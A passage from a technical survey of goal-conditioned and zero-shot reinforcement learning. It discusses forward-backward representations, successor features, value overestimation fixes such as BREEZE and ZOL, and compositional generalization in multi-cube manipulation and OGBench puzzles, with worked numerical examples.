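*DAGR* starts from the learned dual code and adjusts it to the agent's current state. It uses cross-attention to select information from the state, with extra weight on parts where the state and goal differ. A gate multiplies the adjustment by a learned factor, which starts at about 0.007 to keep the adjustment very small early in training.

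The table shows GCIVL's success rate for each of three kinds of goal input. The first two columns of results come from the earlier paper on dual codes.

| Task | Raw goal | Dual code | DAGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, large maze | 52% | 46% | 41% |
| Ant, large maze | 16% | 28% | 82% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 27% | 29% | 83% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 3% | 3% | 62% |
| Two cubes | 35% | 60% | 35% |
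| Scene with several objects | 46% | 72% | 59% |

The large gains are in mazes where the robot's body takes up most of the state, the same kind of maze where Fourier features helped. This suggests that DAGR may work partly by giving the network another way to use the agent's position. The exact-distance experiments give this some support. In the large ant maze, cross-attention alone added 23 points, but when the state already had its own position code it added only 9, with an interval that included zero.

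DAGR's ablations are also evidence against the idea that its gains come from highlighting differences between state and goal. Without the part that does this, success in the large ant maze stayed at 85.4%, the same as for the full method in that set of runs. Success fell to 59.8% without the gate and to 11.7% without the direct path that carries the original goal code past the adjustment.

On the two-cube task, part of the drop in DAGR's score may come from a normalisation step that can give different goals the same code. The step subtracts a code's average and divides by its standard deviation, so (1, 2, 3), (2, 4, 6) and (5, 6, 7) all become approximately (−1.22, 0, 1.22). In the original dual code, doubling φ(g) doubles the value estimate ψ(s)·φ(g), so the discarded scale can carry information about distance. Two versions that pass the original code through without normalisation scored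 43.4% and 42.3%, compared with 34.7% for standard DAGR and 60% for the dual code alone.

That recovery is only indirect evidence of goal aliasing. The proof shows that normalisation merges any two codes that differ only in average and scale, but not that the cube task contains such a pair. Each code has 256 numbers, so two real goals are unlikely to match exactly after normalisation. The network may instead have performed poorly on codes whose scale had changed, even if every goal remained distinct.

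## Forward-backward representations: turning a goal or reward into a latent vector

Each goal code in the maze experiments stands for one place to reach. A request such as "fetch the cup but stay away from the stove" can't be expressed that way and needs a reward function. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, an agent trains offline on data without rewards, then must act on any reward function or goal a user gives it, with no further learning or planning. The main methods convert the request into a vector z and run a policy that takes z as an input. When a request is unfamiliar, errors can occur in the conversion as well as in the policy's behaviour.

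### Values as inner products

Suppose the reward in each state is a weighted sum of features, r(s) = φ(s)·w. The features φ(s) describe the state, and the weights w describe the task. The successor features of a policy π are the discounted features it can expect to collect:

$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\varphi(s_{t+1})\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\,a_0=a,\,\pi\Big]$$

The weights are the same at every step, so they factor out of the sum, leaving Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·w. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) developed this from an older method that counts expected visits to each state, and *Robust Successor Features* (2026) still makes the same linear assumption.

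For example, suppose the two features are coffee and food, and a policy reaches a coffee shop on its first step and a restaurant on its third. With γ = 0.9, its successor features are (1, 0.81). For a task with weights (1, 2), the policy is worth 1 + 1.62 = 2.62. If the user now dislikes coffee and the weights become (−1, 2), the agent can compute the policy's new value, −1 + 1.62 = 0.62, without any new experience.

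### A reward that the features cannot express

If no weights z reproduce the reward exactly, the usual method is to choose the z that minimises the average squared error between r(s) and φ(s)·z over the dataset. The agent then pursues φ(s)·z instead of r(s).

One example is a 5 × 5 grid with coordinates from −2 to 2, where the two features are the coordinates themselves. The user wants the agent at (1, 0), so the reward is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. If every cell is equally common, least squares gives z = (0.02, 0), and the nearest expressible reward is 0.02x. This reward is highest along the right-hand edge, so the agent walks past (1, 0) and settles at x = 2, in any row. If the goal is the centre, z is (0, 0), so the expressible reward is 0 everywhere and the agent gains nothing by moving. Both failures occur even if the agent has learned everything perfectly.

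Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, found a similar problem in a simulated maze. Successor features failed there when the underlying features came from an autoencoder or several other standard encoders. The paper's explanation is that the maze state is already close to a pair of coordinates, so the encoders had little to change, and rewards of the form ax + by cannot single out a goal.

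Two well-chosen features can be enough for an agent to reach its goal. On a circular track with eight positions, let the features of position s be the cosine and sine of its angle. For a goal at position g, the linear combination of these features closest to the original reward is 0.25 at g, 0.18 at the two adjacent positions, and −0.25 directly opposite. The features cannot represent the original reward exactly, but this approximation peaks at the goal and falls steadily with distance, so the agent takes the shorter way round. Touati and colleagues note that on a grid with d dimensions, 2d such features are enough to reach every cell.

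A reward outside the span of the features therefore causes harm only when the reward that replaces it leads to different behaviour. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that performance guarantees are also possible for tasks with rewards outside the span. Choosing the features before the tasks are known is still difficult. *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (2019) points out that assuming rewards are linear in the features does not by itself exclude any reward, since a feature could equal the reward. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the dependence on features "the curse of φ" and adds that errors may compound because the features and the successor features are trained in separate stages.

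### One network for many policies

Each set of successor features evaluates a single policy. Given a new task, an agent with several stored policies can evaluate all of them and take the action with the highest value, a method called generalised policy improvement. It fails when no stored policy behaves at all like the new task requires.

Borsa and colleagues illustrate this with a traveller who has learned to find the best coffee shop and the best restaurant. Other places serve both, but she has to search for them, which carries a penalty. Suppose she now wants coffee and food equally, with weights (0.71, 0.71), and the penalty is 0.05. Going straight to the coffee shop is worth 0.71, while searching and then choosing a place that serves both equally well is worth 0.95. But she never searches, because both stored policies would still go to a coffee shop or a restaurant afterward, which makes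 searching worth only 0.66 under either policy.

A universal successor features approximator is a single network, ψ(s, a, z), that estimates the successor features of the policy suited to task z. Given a new task w′, the agent can query the network at z = w′, at the training tasks, or at both. The error bound has one term for the distance between w′ and the nearest queried task, and another for the largest error among the queried estimates. Querying at w′ reduces the first term to zero but may raise the second, because the network may estimate that policy's successor features poorly.

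The experiments used a three-dimensional room containing televisions, balls, hats and balloons. Each of the four training tasks rewarded collecting one type of object. The test tasks used new combinations of weights, some of them negative, so the agent sometimes had to avoid objects for the first time. All the agents generalised quite well, and those with successor features did considerably better than ordinary universal value functions. Querying the successor-feature agents at the training tasks worked better than querying them only at the new task. Adding the new task to the queries sometimes made performance worse, especially when rewards were negative.

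The likely reason is that the network had rarely trained on such vectors. During training, z came from a Gaussian around each training task. The task (1, −1, 0, 0) is one unit from the nearest training task, which is 3.2 standard deviations at the original variance of 0.1. Raising the variance to 0.5 reduced the distance to 1.4 standard deviations, and queries at the new task alone then did almost as well as queries at the training tasks. This is evidence about reward weights outside the training tasks, but the designers supplied the four features and every object type was familiar.

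### How forward-backward representations work

Forward-backward representations, or FB, learn the features and their discounted sums together. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) introduced them. They start from the successor measure M, which gives the expected discounted number of visits to each part of the state space. FB approximates it as a product:

$$M(s,a,x)\approx \rho(x)\,\big[F(s,a,z)\cdot B(x)\big]$$

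Here x is a possible future state, and ρ(x) is its share of the dataset. The forward network F summarises where the policy for vector z goes after taking action a in state s, and the backward network B summarises how to reach x. Multiplying the visits by the reward and adding them up gives the value:

$$Q(s,a)\approx F(s,a,z)\cdot z,\qquad z=\sum_{x}\rho(x)\,r(x)\,B(x)$$

The vector z is the average of reward times B over the states in the dataset. The policy then picks the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z.

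Suppose states beside the cup make up 10% of the data and have B = (1, 0), and states beside the stove make up another 10% and have B = (0, 1). With a reward of 1 at the cup and −1 at the stove, z = (0.1, −0.1). If F is (5, 2) for a step left, the expected discounted visits are 0.5 to the cup and 0.2 to the stove, so the value is 0.3. If F is (6, 4) for a step right, the expected visits are 0.6 and 0.4, so the value is 0.2. The agent steps left, even though a step right would take it to the cup more often.

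For a single goal g, the vector is z = B(g), which makes the backward network a goal encoder. Unlike the policy of an ordinary contrastive agent, an FB policy never receives the raw goal, so two goals with the same B(g) produce the same behaviour.

FB learns by bootstrapping: for each recorded step, training moves the predicted visits to a random dataset state towards the discounted prediction from the next state, with an extra term that counts the state just entered. As in contrastive training, no loss term directly trains B(g) when g is missing from the dataset. F and the policy train on randomly sampled vectors z. An unfamiliar goal may therefore produce a z like those used in training, and the agent then goes competently to some other state. It may also produce a z unlike those used in training, and the policy may then not act sensibly.

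The 2021 paper proves that an exact factorisation gives an optimal policy for every reward. Touati and colleagues point out that in continuous spaces an exact factorisation needs infinitely many dimensions. With finitely many, FB is exactly optimal only for rewards in the span of B, the same limit that successor features have. Setting every feature to zero satisfies the successor-feature equation, but setting F and B to zero does not satisfy FB's, so FB avoids this failure.

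### The first broad comparison

Touati and colleagues compared FB with ten kinds of successor features on 13 tasks, including walking, running and reaching 20 goals in a maze. The vectors had 50 dimensions, or 100 in the maze. The agents trained on exploratory data, then received 10,000 states labelled with rewards, except in the maze, where they received the goal itself. The team scored them against TD3, a standard algorithm trained separately on each task's rewards using the same data.

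FB reached 81% of TD3's score on average, and 85% on its best dataset. The best successor features, which came from the graph Laplacian and resemble the sines and cosines above, reached 74%. Newer methods have since done better. The rewards were new to the agents, but the team did not exclude any region of states, and all the environments were deterministic. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about goals that the dataset never reaches.

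### Representation, inference and policy

An FB agent can fail because of its representation, its inference of z, or its policy network. The representation fails if F and B predict the wrong visits, or if no z can express the reward well enough. Inference fails if a good z exists but the goal or reward is converted into a worse one. Even with a suitable z and accurate predictions, the policy network may choose poor actions, because with continuous actions it only approximates the best one.

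Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, separated some of these faults by adding noise to the inputs of different networks. The agent misidentified the task when the inputs to B were noisy and its own state when the inputs to F and the policy were noisy, two errors that a low score alone does not distinguish.

The three failures below begin in different places, although each can affect the others.

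### Inflated values from small or poor datasets

FB's training target includes an action chosen by the current policy, which may be missing from the dataset. This causes the same bootstrapping error that Actionable Models had to correct, but here it affects a whole family of policies. Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2023), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, trained FB on maze datasets of different sizes and quality. As the data became scarcer or less varied, the predicted values rose, while the returns of all the resulting policies stayed low.

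In a further test, they removed every leftward action from a maze dataset. The remaining data still contained what the agent needed to reach two goals, but FB overestimated the value of the missing actions and reached neither goal.

They tried two penalties based on conservative Q-learning. The value-conservative version lowers F(s, a, z)·z for unrecorded actions and raises it for recorded ones. With this penalty, the agent reached both goals in the altered maze. The measure-conservative version lowers the predicted visits to a dataset state s⁺, given by F(s, a, z)·B(s⁺). A third version, called "directed", penalises values only for vectors of the form z = B(s⁺).

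The table gives their average scores over 17 tasks and three types of dataset, first with 100,000 transitions from each dataset and then with all the data. The averages leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. A dash means no result was reported.

| Method | 100,000 transitions | Full data |
|---|---|---|
| FB | 99 | 256 |
| Directed penalty | 108 | – |
| Measure-conservative | 136 | 271 |
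| Value-conservative | 148 | 267 |

The penalties matter most when data are scarce, because with more data the policy's chosen actions are more likely to resemble recorded ones. On the small datasets, agents trained with either main penalty even outperformed conservative Q-learning agents trained separately on each task.

The directed penalty, which improved the score by only 9 points, covers only vectors that correspond to dataset states, much as Actionable Models applied its penalty only to goals from the dataset. The value-conservative penalty also covers other vectors sampled during training, and it improved the score by 49 points. Pessimism evidently worked better when it covered more of the space of possible tasks. This is especially relevant to unfamiliar goals, although the team did not test goals from excluded regions.

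The penalties do not produce good performance on every dataset. All the zero-shot methods did poorly on 100,000 transitions of random behaviour. On another benchmark with narrower data, FB reached only 10% of conservative Q-learning's score. The two penalties raised FB's score there by factors of 5.6 and 6.8, but it remained below conservative Q-learning's.

### Predicted visits below zero

Expected visits cannot be negative, and their total is fixed. With γ = 0.98, F·B should therefore average 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50 over the dataset's states, provided the data cover everywhere the policy goes. A single value can correctly be much larger than 50, because F·B is measured relative to how common a state is in the data.

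Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, checked these predictions on two walking-robot tasks. FB produced many negative values and some enormous ones, and these errors carried over into its action values. The measure-conservative penalty moved the predictions towards a plausible range but left considerable errors. The team attributes the errors to unrecorded actions, networks that are not expressive enough, and a training objective that does too little to fix the scale. Enlarging the original networks did not help.

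Their method, BREEZE, makes three changes:

- A separate network learns the value of each state for each z, using only recorded actions and the asymmetric loss described earlier. Its estimate replaces the value of the policy's own next action in part of FB's training.
- The policy imitates recorded actions, with more weight on better ones. It is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an action over several steps and can represent several distinct good actions. The agent samples several candidates and takes the one with the highest F·z.
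- Attention layers replace the simpler networks in F and B.

*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) proposes an alternative that also avoids unrecorded actions by taking the next action in its training target from the dataset.

Zheng and colleagues tested BREEZE on samples of 100,000 transitions. Some of their results appear below, with the exploration method that collected each dataset in brackets. The scores are raw returns, so they can be compared only within a row.

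| Robot and dataset | FB | Value-conservative | Measure-conservative | BREEZE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (RND) | 264 | 350 | 287 | 525 |
| Arm (RND) | 7 | 9 | 13 | 36 |
| Quadruped (RND) | 176 | 233 | 123 | 474 |
| Walker (APS) | 370 | 416 | 389 | 539 |
| Quadruped (Proto) | 198 | 106 | 240 | 181 |

BREEZE had the highest average in 11 of the 12 small-data settings, all but the quadruped on Proto data. On the full datasets, it beat FB in every setting. HILP, which learns a space where distances reflect travel times, scored slightly higher than BREEZE in two settings and clearly higher in one (715 against 663). These full-data scores come from the best checkpoint during training, and identifying that checkpoint requires access to test rewards.

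Results with the full data are also mixed for the earlier penalties. In Zheng and colleagues' runs, the value-conservative version scored below FB in 10 of 12 settings, while Jeen and colleagues had found a small average gain. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so the safest conclusion is that the penalty helps mainly when data are scarce.

BREEZE also changes the policy, so its gains cannot all come from more plausible predictions of visits. On one arm dataset, replacing the diffusion policy with a simpler one cut the score from 132 to 45, while restoring the original F and B networks cut it to 82. On one walker dataset, the simpler policy scored 707, slightly more than the full method's 693. Errors in the representation and in the policy both matter, to degrees that vary with the task. The diffusion policy also takes more computation than the simpler one.

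### A vector fitted to the busiest states

Even with reasonable networks, the conversion from reward to vector can favour the states that appear most often in the dataset. This can go badly, for example in a corridor with positions 0, 1 and 2 and rewards of 0, 1 and −1. The features are a constant and the position, so the agent can represent only rewards that are linear in position. Positions 0 and 1 each make up 49% of the dataset, and position 2 makes up the other 2%.

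Least squares fits the two common positions closely and gives rewards of about 0.1, 0.8 and 1.5 for positions 0, 1 and 2. The agent therefore walks to position 2, the worst place in the corridor. If all three positions counted equally, the fitted rewards would be 0.5, 0 and −0.5, and the agent would go to position 0, which avoids the penalty but still isn't the best choice.

Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, showed a similar bias on a two-dimensional ring where the data became sparser towards the outer edge. They used FB to represent rewards shaped like a square, two circles and a cross. The standard vector produced smooth blurs that reflected the dense inner region, but another vector, used with the same networks, recovered the shapes. They conclude that the error comes from how the vector is inferred, not from the representation.

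How often each state appears in the data affects the least-squares vector only when the features can't express the reward exactly. The fit must then have errors in some states, and these frequencies determine which ones. In the corridor, a third feature would remove the bias.

Another weakness of FB's own formula, z = E[r(s)B(s)], is that z depends on how often each state appears among the labelled samples. Suppose cup and stove states were equally common in training, but 90% of the labelled states are beside the cup. A task that rewards both equally then gets z = (0.9, 0.1), and the agent values the cup nine times as highly as the stove. *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) notes that multiplying z by the inverse covariance of the features, as successor features do, removes this dependence for any reward in the features' span.

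Asadulaev and colleagues correct the inference by searching for a better z after training. Their method, ZOL, starts from the standard vector. For each candidate z, it estimates how often the policy would visit each recorded state, relative to how often that state appears in the dataset. ZOL computes this ratio from the FB representations without extra training, as (1 − γ) times the average of F over starting states, multiplied by B. It then reweights the real rewards by these ratios and adjusts z to raise the weighted total.

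In the corridor, a policy that spends 80% of its time at position 2 would give that position a weight of 0.8/0.02 = 40. The real reward of −1 then counts heavily against the policy, and the search moves to another z. Penalties discourage extreme weights and large departures from the original vector. The correction relies on the same F and B that Zheng and colleagues found to produce negative visit counts. ZOL converts negative ratios to positive ones, but this doesn't make them accurate.

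On 16 simulated control tasks, ZOL raised FB's average score from 592.5 to 627.2, or about 6%. The paper's 10% figure is the average of the percentage gains on each task, which gives low-scoring tasks more weight. Scores rose from 125 to 190 on one running task and from 165 to 225 on one maze goal, but most of the walking robot's scores barely changed. The reported variation is between 100 trials, so it does not measure how much the results would change if the networks were retrained.

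On eight OGBench datasets, average success rose only from 45% to 47%, and ZOL did worse than FB on three. More search steps tended to lower performance slightly, probably because the search began to exploit errors in the estimated ratios.

ZOL helps little with a goal outside the dataset, because every recorded state then has a reward of 0. The estimated return is therefore 0 for every z, which gives the search no basis for choosing between vectors. Detecting that the goal is unfamiliar would require another signal, such as disagreement among several forward networks. Asadulaev and colleagues acknowledge that their correction is limited when a task requires sustained behaviour outside the data.

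### Optimising the features for a stated set of tasks

FB and most successor-feature methods train their features for one objective but are evaluated on another, the average return over a set of test tasks. Ollivier proposes choosing a prior, a probability distribution over tasks, and training the features directly to maximize average return under it.

Because z has limited size, many rewards must share the same z. He proves that the best policy for each z is the optimal policy for the average of the rewards that share it, weighted by their probability. Suppose two equally distant goals share a vector, and under the prior the first is requested 70% of the time. The average reward is then 0.7 at the first goal and 0.3 at the second. If the agent can stay at only one of them, it does best to go to the first every time. When a user asks for the second, the agent still goes to the first, because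 that is the best policy for the vector it was given. The training objective does not favor choosing between the goals at random, so the only remedy is to choose better which rewards share a vector.

Ollivier shows that successor features already imply a prior over rewards. Their standard procedure is optimal on average for "white noise" rewards, in which each state's reward is independent of the others. He also proposes priors with rewards that change smoothly between successive states, with one randomly chosen goal, or with several scattered goals of different weights. The optimality result for successor features does not generally hold for random goals. He suggests mixing several priors, and warns that priors that contain only dense, normally distributed rewards can produce unexpectedly narrow features.

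He also suggests training the FB policy on the reward that z represents, computed from B, instead of relying on F to define the best action. The two approaches agree only if F is perfect, so this could stop some errors in F from reaching the policy.

A task with zero probability under the prior has no effect on the training objective, so the features may fail to distinguish it from a task that needs different behaviour. A broader prior reduces this risk, but only for tasks the data cover. Ollivier's random-goal and scattered-goal priors both draw goals from states in the dataset. A shelf that never appears in the dataset has zero probability under either prior, so a designer who expects requests for it would need to collect data that include it.

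## Multi-object tasks: new combinations of familiar goals

A designer can collect data for every shelf an object might go on, but the number of ways to arrange several objects grows too fast to cover them all. An agent must therefore handle combinations it never saw in training, an ability researchers call compositional generalization. Most of the evidence comes from simulated robot arms that rearrange cubes. Agents that represent each object separately can handle more cubes than they trained with, though less reliably. In these experiments, researchers varied the number, colour or spacing of the cubes, but did not deliberately exclude particular combinations of positions from training.

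### Counting the combinations

Suppose three objects each slide along their own rail with ten positions. There are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible goals, but ten arrangements are enough to show every object in every position: all three at position 1, all three at position 2, and so on. The other 990 goals are new combinations of familiar positions, like the off-diagonal point (3,1) in the earlier example. With 100 well-chosen arrangements, a dataset can also include every pair of positions for every pair of objects. That still leaves out 900 goals, and in some of them a third object may get in the way of the other two.

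If training draws each object's position at random, all 1,000 goals are in the goal support, even if the agent encounters only 100 of them. A goal is outside the support only if the designer rules it out, for example by never putting the first object on the left when the second is on the right.

A new number of objects is a different kind of novelty. If an agent trained only with three cubes, every arrangement of six cubes is outside the support of its training goals, wherever the cubes are. A new attribute value is another kind. For example, a user might ask for an orange cube when no training cube was orange.

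An agent given a new combination might complete only part of the goal, such as placing two of three cubes. It might swap objects, for example by putting the red cube on the blue cube's target. Or it might build a familiar arrangement instead of the requested one, as the agent on the diagonal did.

### Splitting images into objects

In *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels*, Haramati, Daniel and Tamar (2024) trained a simulated arm to push coloured cubes to the positions shown in goal images. Two cameras view the table. An image model called Deep Latent Particles turns each image into 24 "particles", each with ten numbers that describe the position, size, depth, transparency and appearance of a small region. The model learned to do this without labels, from 600,000 images of an arm moving at random.

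The policy and the value network then process these particles using attention, in which each particle takes a weighted average of information from others:

1. The particles from the current images exchange information, so the agent can take account of cubes that are in the way.
2. Each current particle collects information from the goal particles.
3. The current particles exchange information again.
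4. The network combines them into one vector and computes an action or a value from it.

In step 2, a current particle xᵢ receives the following from the goal particles yⱼ:

$$z_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v(y_j),\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp\big(q(x_i)\cdot k(y_j)/\sqrt d\big)}{\sum_l \exp\big(q(x_i)\cdot k(y_l)/\sqrt d\big)}$$

Here q, k and v are learned functions, and d is the length of their output vectors. No separate procedure matches cubes to goals, because the weights α do it. Suppose the red cube's match score (the number inside the exponential) is 3 for the red goal and 0 for the green goal. The weights are then 0.95 and 0.05. If the red goal is at 10 cm and the green goal at 30 cm, the average is about 11 cm, close to the correct target. If the two goals looked identical, the weights would be equal and the average would be 20 cm, which is neither target. (The real network computes several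 such averages at once, so it can keep more information than this.)

The network applies the same functions to every particle, and the order of the particles does not matter. It can therefore take any number of cubes as input, but it will not necessarily perform well with every number.

### More cubes than in training

The agent trained online, using hindsight relabeling, on three cubes at a time, with colours drawn from a set of six. Its reward was based on the cubes' true distances from their targets, which the simulator supplied. The team then tested it on 400 random goals for each number of cubes.

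| Cubes in the test | All cubes placed | Average share of cubes placed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 96.3% | 98.1% |
| 3 (as in training) | 83.8% | 94.2% |
| 4 | 72.3% | 91.2% |
| 5 | 57.0% | 87.6% |
| 6 | 39.8% | 82.6% |

Part of the decline would occur even if extra cubes didn't make each placement harder, because the agent has more chances to misplace one. If it placed each cube correctly 94.2% of the time, independently of the others, it would place all six about 70% of the time. The measured rate is 39.8%, so the extra cubes also make each placement harder.

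With six cubes, the agent placed 82.6% of them on average (last column), including the episodes in which it placed all six. In the failed episodes, it therefore placed an average of about 4.3 cubes. The agent usually failed by placing only some of the cubes, and it had not lost its basic skill.

The image model had already trained on scenes with six cubes, so the number of cubes was new only to the policy and the value network. The number of cubes used to train the agent also mattered. An agent trained with one cube did badly with two, and an agent trained with two got much worse with each extra cube. Haramati, Daniel and Tamar suggest that training with three cubes produces more situations where the cubes interfere with one another.

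They also gave the agent a goal image with three cubes of different colours and put twelve cubes on the table, four of each colour. The agent gathered the cubes around the targets of matching colour. They show this in pictures and videos but give no success rate.

### When one cube blocks another

SMORL, the agent from the 2020 study of object-centric representations, works on one object from the goal at a time, on the assumption that it can move each into place without regard to the others. Haramati, Daniel and Tamar tested this assumption with a corridor just wide enough for one cube. The goal puts the red cube at the rear and the green cube at the front, or the reverse. If the front cube goes in first, it blocks the rear cube, and the arm cannot pull a cube out. SMORL did much worse on this task than the agent with attention between cubes, even when SMORL received exact positions and the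 other agent only camera images. Both agents had trained in the corridor, so the failure came from SMORL's design rather than an unfamiliar goal.

In a second test, the agents trained on three randomly scattered targets and then had to place the cubes side by side. When the agents were given exact positions, the attention agent's success rate hardly changed, from 97.8% to 96.3%, while SMORL's fell from 93.2% to 71.6%. With camera images, the attention agent's success rate also fell, from 91.9% to 71.0%. Adjacent targets were probably rare in training but not impossible, so this is evidence about unusual combinations that training could have produced.

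The team also proved a bound on how far value errors can grow as objects are added. It assumes that the correct value for N objects has the form

$$Q^*(s_1,\dots,s_N,a)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}w_{ij}\,v^*(s_j,a)$$

where the weights wᵢⱼ add up to 1 for each i. Suppose that, with up to M objects, the learned values are within ε of the correct ones and the learned weights within δ. With k more objects, where k is less than M, the value error is then at most

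$$3\varepsilon+\frac{3(M+k)+2}{1-\gamma}\,\delta$$

For an agent trained with up to three cubes, this covers tests with up to five, but not six or twelve. The bound is also loose. With γ = 0.98 and five cubes, δ is multiplied by 850, so a weight error of 0.01 allows a value error of 8.5 on a scale from 0 to 50.

The corridor violates the assumption behind the bound. When N is 1, the formula reduces to v*, so v* is the value of an object on its own. The value for two objects is then a weighted average of their separate values and cannot be lower than both. Suppose the green cube is already at the front, with a value of 50, and the red cube would be worth 48 alone. If the green cube blocks the red one and cuts its value to 20, the pair is worth (50 + 20)/2 = 35, less than either separate value. The real network has several layers and can represent such cases, as its success in the corridor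 shows, but the theorem does not cover them.

### Merged cubes and unfamiliar colours

Attention between objects helps only if the image model separates them. Haramati, Daniel and Tamar replaced Deep Latent Particles with Slot Attention, which divides an image among a fixed number of vectors called slots. The agent still learned to move one cube, but its success rate with two cubes was about 0%. Slot Attention often put both cubes in the same slot, and the agent learned to push both to the midpoint between their targets.

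If the red target is at 10 cm and the green target at 30 cm, the agent takes both cubes to the midpoint, 20 cm. It would do the same if the targets were swapped. This is goal aliasing followed by wrong-goal pursuit. Each cube's goal was familiar, so training on more varied individual goals alone would not have fixed the problem.

Unfamiliar colours caused a similar confusion. Deep Latent Particles represents a new colour as the nearest one from its training, so brown becomes green, orange becomes yellow and pink becomes purple. If a brown and a green cube appear together, the goal seems to contain two green cubes, and the agent cannot tell which one belongs where. Success fell from 91.9% to 55.0% with colours new to both the image model and the policy, and to 37.9% with colours new only to the policy. The team suspects that the particular mix of colours matters more than whether the image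 model was trained on each one. In both tests, the agent still placed more than 70% of the cubes on average, but the results do not include how often it swapped two of them.

When tested on new kinds of blocks, the agent succeeded 90.2% of the time with star-shaped blocks and 75.1% with cubes 20 times as heavy, but only 2.6% with blocks twice as long and twice as wide. The image model represented the large blocks as groups of cubes, so the agent had little information about how they would move.

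### Discretized goal codes

*Discrete Factorial Representations as an Abstraction for Goal Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts the structure in the goal's code instead of in the policy. Such a code generally has several parts, or factors, each of which takes one entry from a fixed list. Three factors with ten entries each can represent 1,000 goals with 30 entries in total. The paper reports better performance on a range of benchmarks when the goal code is both discrete and factorial.

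A new goal can then have a code made entirely of familiar entries. But the policy can use that code correctly only if each entry keeps its meaning when the other entries change. The paper leaves open how closely the factors match real properties of the environment and whether the codes can be made compositional.

Factors that do not match the objects can lead to the wrong arrangement. Suppose a red cube and a blue cube can each go on the left or the right, and training covers every arrangement except both on the right. One factor records the red cube's side, and the other records whether the two cubes are on the same side. The missing arrangement then has the code "red right, same side". In training, the blue cube was always on the left when the red cube was on the right, so the policy may put it there again, producing a familiar arrangement instead of the requested one. If the second factor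 recorded the blue cube's side instead, training would have included "blue right", with the red cube on the left.

Even a separate factor for each cube is not enough in the corridor, because the order in which to move the cubes depends on both "red at the rear" and "green at the front". A policy that responds to each factor separately may push the green cube in before the red one.

### Bilinear value networks

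Hong, Yang and Agrawal (2022), in *Bilinear value networks*, split the value estimate instead:

$$Q(s,a,g)=f(s,a)\cdot\varphi(s,g)$$

The vector f describes the local effect of an action, and φ describes how the current state relates to the goal. For a given state, the action and the goal affect the value only through the product of these two vectors. The team reports that this design needs less data and transfers better to out-of-distribution goals than earlier methods, both on simulated Fetch robot arm tasks and on dexterous robot hand tasks. *OGBench* describes most Fetch tasks as single actions, such as one pick-and-place movement, so the results provide little evidence about new combinations of objects.

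The split limits which values the network can represent. Suppose a panel has ten buttons, each of ten goals requires a different one, and the value is 1 for the right button and 0 for the others. A table of these values, with a row for each button and a column for each goal, has rank 10. Vectors with 8 entries can reproduce only tables of rank 8 or less, so some values will be wrong. The agent may still press the right button, since even vectors with 2 entries can give that button the highest value if they are spaced evenly around a circle.

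This assumption is about actions and goals, and does not require the objects to be independent. φ receives the whole goal, so it can in principle represent one cube blocking another. But if no target blocked another in training, φ could fit the data by adding a separate contribution for each cube. In the corridor, pushing the green cube in first would then earn full credit for the green cube and no penalty for blocking the red one.

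### Cubes and button puzzles in *OGBench*

In the cube datasets of *OGBench*, a scripted policy repeatedly picks a random cube and puts it in a random place or on top of another cube. At test time, the agent must move, stack, swap or permute up to four cubes. These goal arrangements are probably in the goal support, since at most their exact combinations of cube positions are new.

The next table gives the highest success rates among the six methods tested at the benchmark's release, for agents given numerical states or camera images.

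| Cubes | Numerical states | Images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 89% |
| 2 | 40% | 39% |
| 3 | 4% | 21% |
| 4 | 0% | 14% |

Later methods have done much better with numerical states. Ke and colleagues reached 84% with one cube, and Hyeon and colleagues reached 69% with two, 41% with three and 28% with four. Other recent methods may have scored higher.

The puzzle tasks, in which the arm has to press the buttons of a Lights Out puzzle, have far more combinations. The largest puzzle has 24 buttons and 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, configurations. Its hardest test needs 24 presses and about 800 steps, or roughly 33 steps per press. If presses in the dataset take about as long, the dataset's 5 million steps contain about 150,000 presses and show less than 1% of the configurations. The table gives the same estimate for the other puzzles, along with the best original result with numerical states.

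| Puzzle | Configurations | Estimated presses in the data | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 512 | 30,000 | 95% |
| 4 × 4 | 65,536 | 30,000 | 26% |
| 4 × 5 | 1.05 million | 90,000 | 14% |
| 4 × 6 | 16.8 million | 150,000 | 12% |

On the smallest puzzle, the 3 × 3, the data probably contain nearly every configuration, so the 95% success rate is a weak test of new combinations. Success drops most at the next size, the 4 × 4, where the data can contain at most about half of the configurations. Longer solutions do not explain this drop, because the 4 × 4 puzzle never needs more than seven presses and the 3 × 3 puzzle can need nine. The drop is consistent with agents struggling with new combinations, but the 4 × 4 puzzle also has more buttons, so the comparison does not prove it.

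*OGBench* also found that policies usually did better when trained only on goals from later in the same trajectory than when also trained on random goals. This was true even of the puzzles, which require stitching. Agents can evidently combine familiar pieces to some extent without training on the tested pairs of start and goal, but the paper describes relying on the network's generalization for this as unsatisfying.

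### Subgoals that move one cube at a time

In *Hierarchical Entity-centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion*, Haramati, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained an offline agent with attention between objects and added a model that proposes subgoals. The subgoal model learns from states a limited number of steps later in recorded trajectories. During a test, it proposes several subgoals. The agent discards those that its value network rates as too far away and pursues the remaining one closest to the final goal. If none is closer to it than the current state, the agent pursues the final goal directly.

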